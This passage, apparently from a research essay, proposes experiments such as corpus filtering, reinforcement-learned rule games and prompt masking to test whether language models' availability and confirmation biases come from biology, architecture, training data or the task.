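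A similar study could remove every account of Wason's and Tversky and Kahneman's experiments from the training data, to see whether models only repeat what they have read about them. The model talkie-1930-13b comes close, because its developers pretrained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) had people predict the model's moral judgements, but researchers could also give it the 2-4-6 task. If the model tested one-sidedly, that could not come from reading about Wason, though it could still come from the way people wrote before 1930.

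The effects of filtering are hard to predict. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 versions of pretraining data. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender score closer to neutral on both stereotype tests, but moved the race score in opposite directions on the two tests.

Linguists have made more precise changes to training text. The 125-million-weight models in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (2025) were trained on text in which "I gave the dog a bone" and "I gave a bone to the dog" were equally common, or on text with all such sentences removed. The models' preference between the two forms came partly from these sentences and partly from indirect evidence elsewhere in the text. Researchers could edit arguments in the same way, replacing half of the sentences that support a preceding claim with objections to it. If a model trained on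 the edited text defended its first answers less, the training data would be at least part of the cause of that confirmation error.

### Rule games without human examples

Researchers could find out whether one-sided testing comes from the task by varying how well it works. By Klayman and Ha's formulas, if the guess and the rule each cover a share p of all cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative one to refute a wrong guess. It is nine times as likely when p is 10%, equally likely at 50%, and one-ninth as likely at 90%.

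Small networks could learn such games by reinforcement learning from random weights, without examples of human play. Each game would have a hidden rule about cards that vary in colour, shape and size, and would begin with one card that fits the rule. On every turn, the network would guess the rule, choose a card to test and receive the result. It would earn a reward for finding the rule and lose a little of the reward for each test. One group of networks would play only with rules that cover 10% of the cards, a second with 50% and a third with 90%.

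If the task causes one-sided testing, the first group should run mostly positive tests and the third mostly negative ones. If the third group still ran mostly positive tests after long training, the architecture or the training method would be a better explanation. The networks might also just copy the card they were shown. Starting half of the games with a card that breaks the rule would reveal this.

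Langsford, Hendrickson and colleagues (2014) tested people on a similar game in *People are sensitive to hypothesis sparsity during category discrimination*. They had 180 people sort 64 pictures of plankton into two types, and the type people were looking for made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the pictures. People could ask for labelled examples of either type. Examples of the rarer type are more informative, and people's requests shifted towards it, although many asked for equal numbers of both.

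Overall, people asked for the type they were looking for in 52% of requests. The task does not explain this small preference, because the 25% and 75% conditions differed only in which type the instructions called the target. If trained networks adapted to the task but did not show this preference, biology or culture might explain it in people. But asking for an example is not quite the same as testing a guess.

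One-sided testing should also depend on how many possible rules a learner can keep in mind. Navarro and Perfors, in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy*, show that positive testing is close to optimal when rules typically cover less than half of the cases and the learner has thought of only a few rules. A learner who can consider all of them should choose a test that splits them in half. With 32 equally likely rules, testing a case that fits 16 of them always leaves 16. Testing a case that fits only 8 leaves 8 rules a quarter of the time and 24 otherwise, an average of 20. If networks with more memory tested less one-sidedly, limited memory would be part of the cause.

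Navarro and Perfors also argue that most natural categories are narrow (most things are not dogs, for example). People may therefore have learned to run positive tests in a world where they usually work, and then carried the habit into Wason's experiment. Researchers could test how long such a habit lasts by moving networks trained on the 10% games to the 90% games, first with their weights fixed and then with further training.

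The same games could measure the weighing form of confirmation error if one answer in ten were false. Bayes' rule gives the right level of confidence after each answer, so researchers could check whether a network lowers its confidence too little after answers that count against its guess.

### What each account predicts

The table shows the results to expect if each cause acted alone. The second and third columns give the networks' answers about storm deaths, and the last column covers games in which negative tests work better.

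| Cause | Skewed reports | Matched reports | Rule games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Near 10% | Near 10% | Mostly negative tests |
| Architecture | Depends on the network | Wrong in some networks | Some networks keep running positive tests |
| Training objective | Near 60% after next-word prediction, lower if training rewards true estimates | Near 10% | Positive tests persist in networks trained to predict records of games, even balanced ones |
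| Corpus | Near 60% in every network | Near 10% | Mostly negative tests, unless the networks first learn from records of one-sided play |
| Task | Near 60% only if counting mentions usually worked in practice questions | Near 10% | Mostly negative tests, but positive ones where those work better |

The results would probably be mixed, because several causes can act together. We could also learn less about biology from these experiments than about design and data. Biology may contribute to an error in people even if the networks make the same error. If the networks don't make it, the reason may be that they lack something other than biology, such as sufficient size.

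### Signs of a shared mechanism

If people and networks both overestimated storm deaths, researchers could test whether the two errors arose in the same way. Ideally, people would read the same island reports as the networks. The program could then give some of the dead memorable names without mentioning them more often. If people overestimated how common those causes of death were and the networks did not, the people's error would come from ease of recall and the networks' from the amount of text about each cause.

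Another way to compare people and models is to try the same remedy on both. Looking for two rules instead of one helped people, but when Jhaveri and colleagues tested models without reasoning, it made most of them do worse. This suggests that those models fail at least partly for a different reason.

A shared mechanism should also produce similar errors on the same items. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (2025) compared people's and models' preferences for the order of phrases, sentence by sentence. How closely they matched depended on the type of sentence, and base models were often closer to people than their instruction-tuned versions were. On the island, people and networks might overestimate deaths from storms by the same amount but disagree about twenty other causes of death.

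Comparing different biases can also help. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, four of the six biases ran opposite to the human direction in every model, which is hard to reconcile with a general human-like way of judging. Even a close match to the human pattern would prove little, because a model trained on human text could have learned the whole pattern from that text.

### Masking words in the prompt

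A much easier test changes only the prompt. Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024), in *Meaningless is better*, replaced meaningful words with arbitrary labels in four experiments totalling 680 prompts. One was a version of the Linda problem, in which a woman with long hair and a colourful coat is reading in a café. The model has to say whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read.

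None of the 80 answers to the original wording was correct, although in 19 of them Gemini refused to choose. When "b321" replaced "artist" and similar labels replaced the other details, 14 of 40 answers were correct. The score was 13 of 40 in a version that added neutral descriptions, such as "a type of occupation". Guessing between the two options would give about 20 of 40 correct answers.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini was right 10 times out of 10 without the descriptions and never with them, while GPT-4 was right once without them and all 10 times with them. Llama 2 was always wrong. The results show that wording affected the answers, but not that masking made the models reason correctly.

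In another experiment, models had to find combinations of traits that occurred at least twice in a small table of animals. GPT-4o found 213 of 235 combinations when the table was accurate, 212 when it contained false facts, such as rabbits with six legs, and 225 when it contained only labels. Chadimová and colleagues suggest that using labels removed interference from what the model had learned in training. But such interference should also have made the false table harder than the accurate one, and GPT-4o did almost equally well on both. Perhaps the labels were easier to tell apart.

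Neither experiment tests availability or confirmation, but researchers could use masking to study both. For example, replacing the names in a list of famous and less famous people with labels would remove the fame but keep the counts. If the error disappeared, it must have depended on what the model had learned about the names. Researchers still wouldn't know whether the corpus or the architecture gave that knowledge too much influence. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* later replaced the content of whole experiments. *The Future of Facts* puts invented words into the training text, so researchers can control what the model learns about them.

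### What would remain uncertain

Training every combination of three architectures, three corpora and ten seeds would take 90 runs. Tice and colleagues' models each took about 20,000 hours on an H100 AI chip, so 90 models of that size would take about 1.8 million hours. Itzhak and colleagues used cross-tuning instead because of such computing demands. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) proposes training a model to predict the effect of a corpus mixture, so that developers don't have to retrain for every mixture.

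Tice and colleagues found that documents about well-behaved AI produced most of their improvement even when they were added only in the last 10% of base training. Changing only that last part would let such studies use less compute, but it would not suit the island experiment, because the networks would already have learned from human text.

Small networks are affordable to train, but they can give misleading results. In Krestnikov's main experiment, the preference for correct solutions over random errors appeared at 86 million weights but not in the smaller models. An availability or confirmation error might also appear only at a larger size. Chan and colleagues found the early frequency habit in both small and large models, which is encouraging, but their finding concerns only one kind of task.

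Invented text can also reintroduce human habits. Tice and colleagues used six language models to write almost 15 million documents, and those models had learned from human writing. If such models wrote the island's news, they might describe the storm deaths more dramatically than other deaths without being asked to. Training on model-written text could also strengthen existing biases, which is the subject of *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026).

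Generating the training text with a simple program avoids this. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further and pretrains a model only on artificial languages, with a small random program generating a new language for every training sequence. But text so unlike ordinary writing may lack whatever feature of that writing causes the errors.

Researchers can train a network without human text, but they cannot raise a person without culture. Everyone they test has both an evolved brain and years of learning from other people, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two influences in humans. Rats and monkeys share much of human biology and do not learn from text, which makes them useful for testing simple choices, but they cannot do tasks that require reading the island's news or stating a rule.
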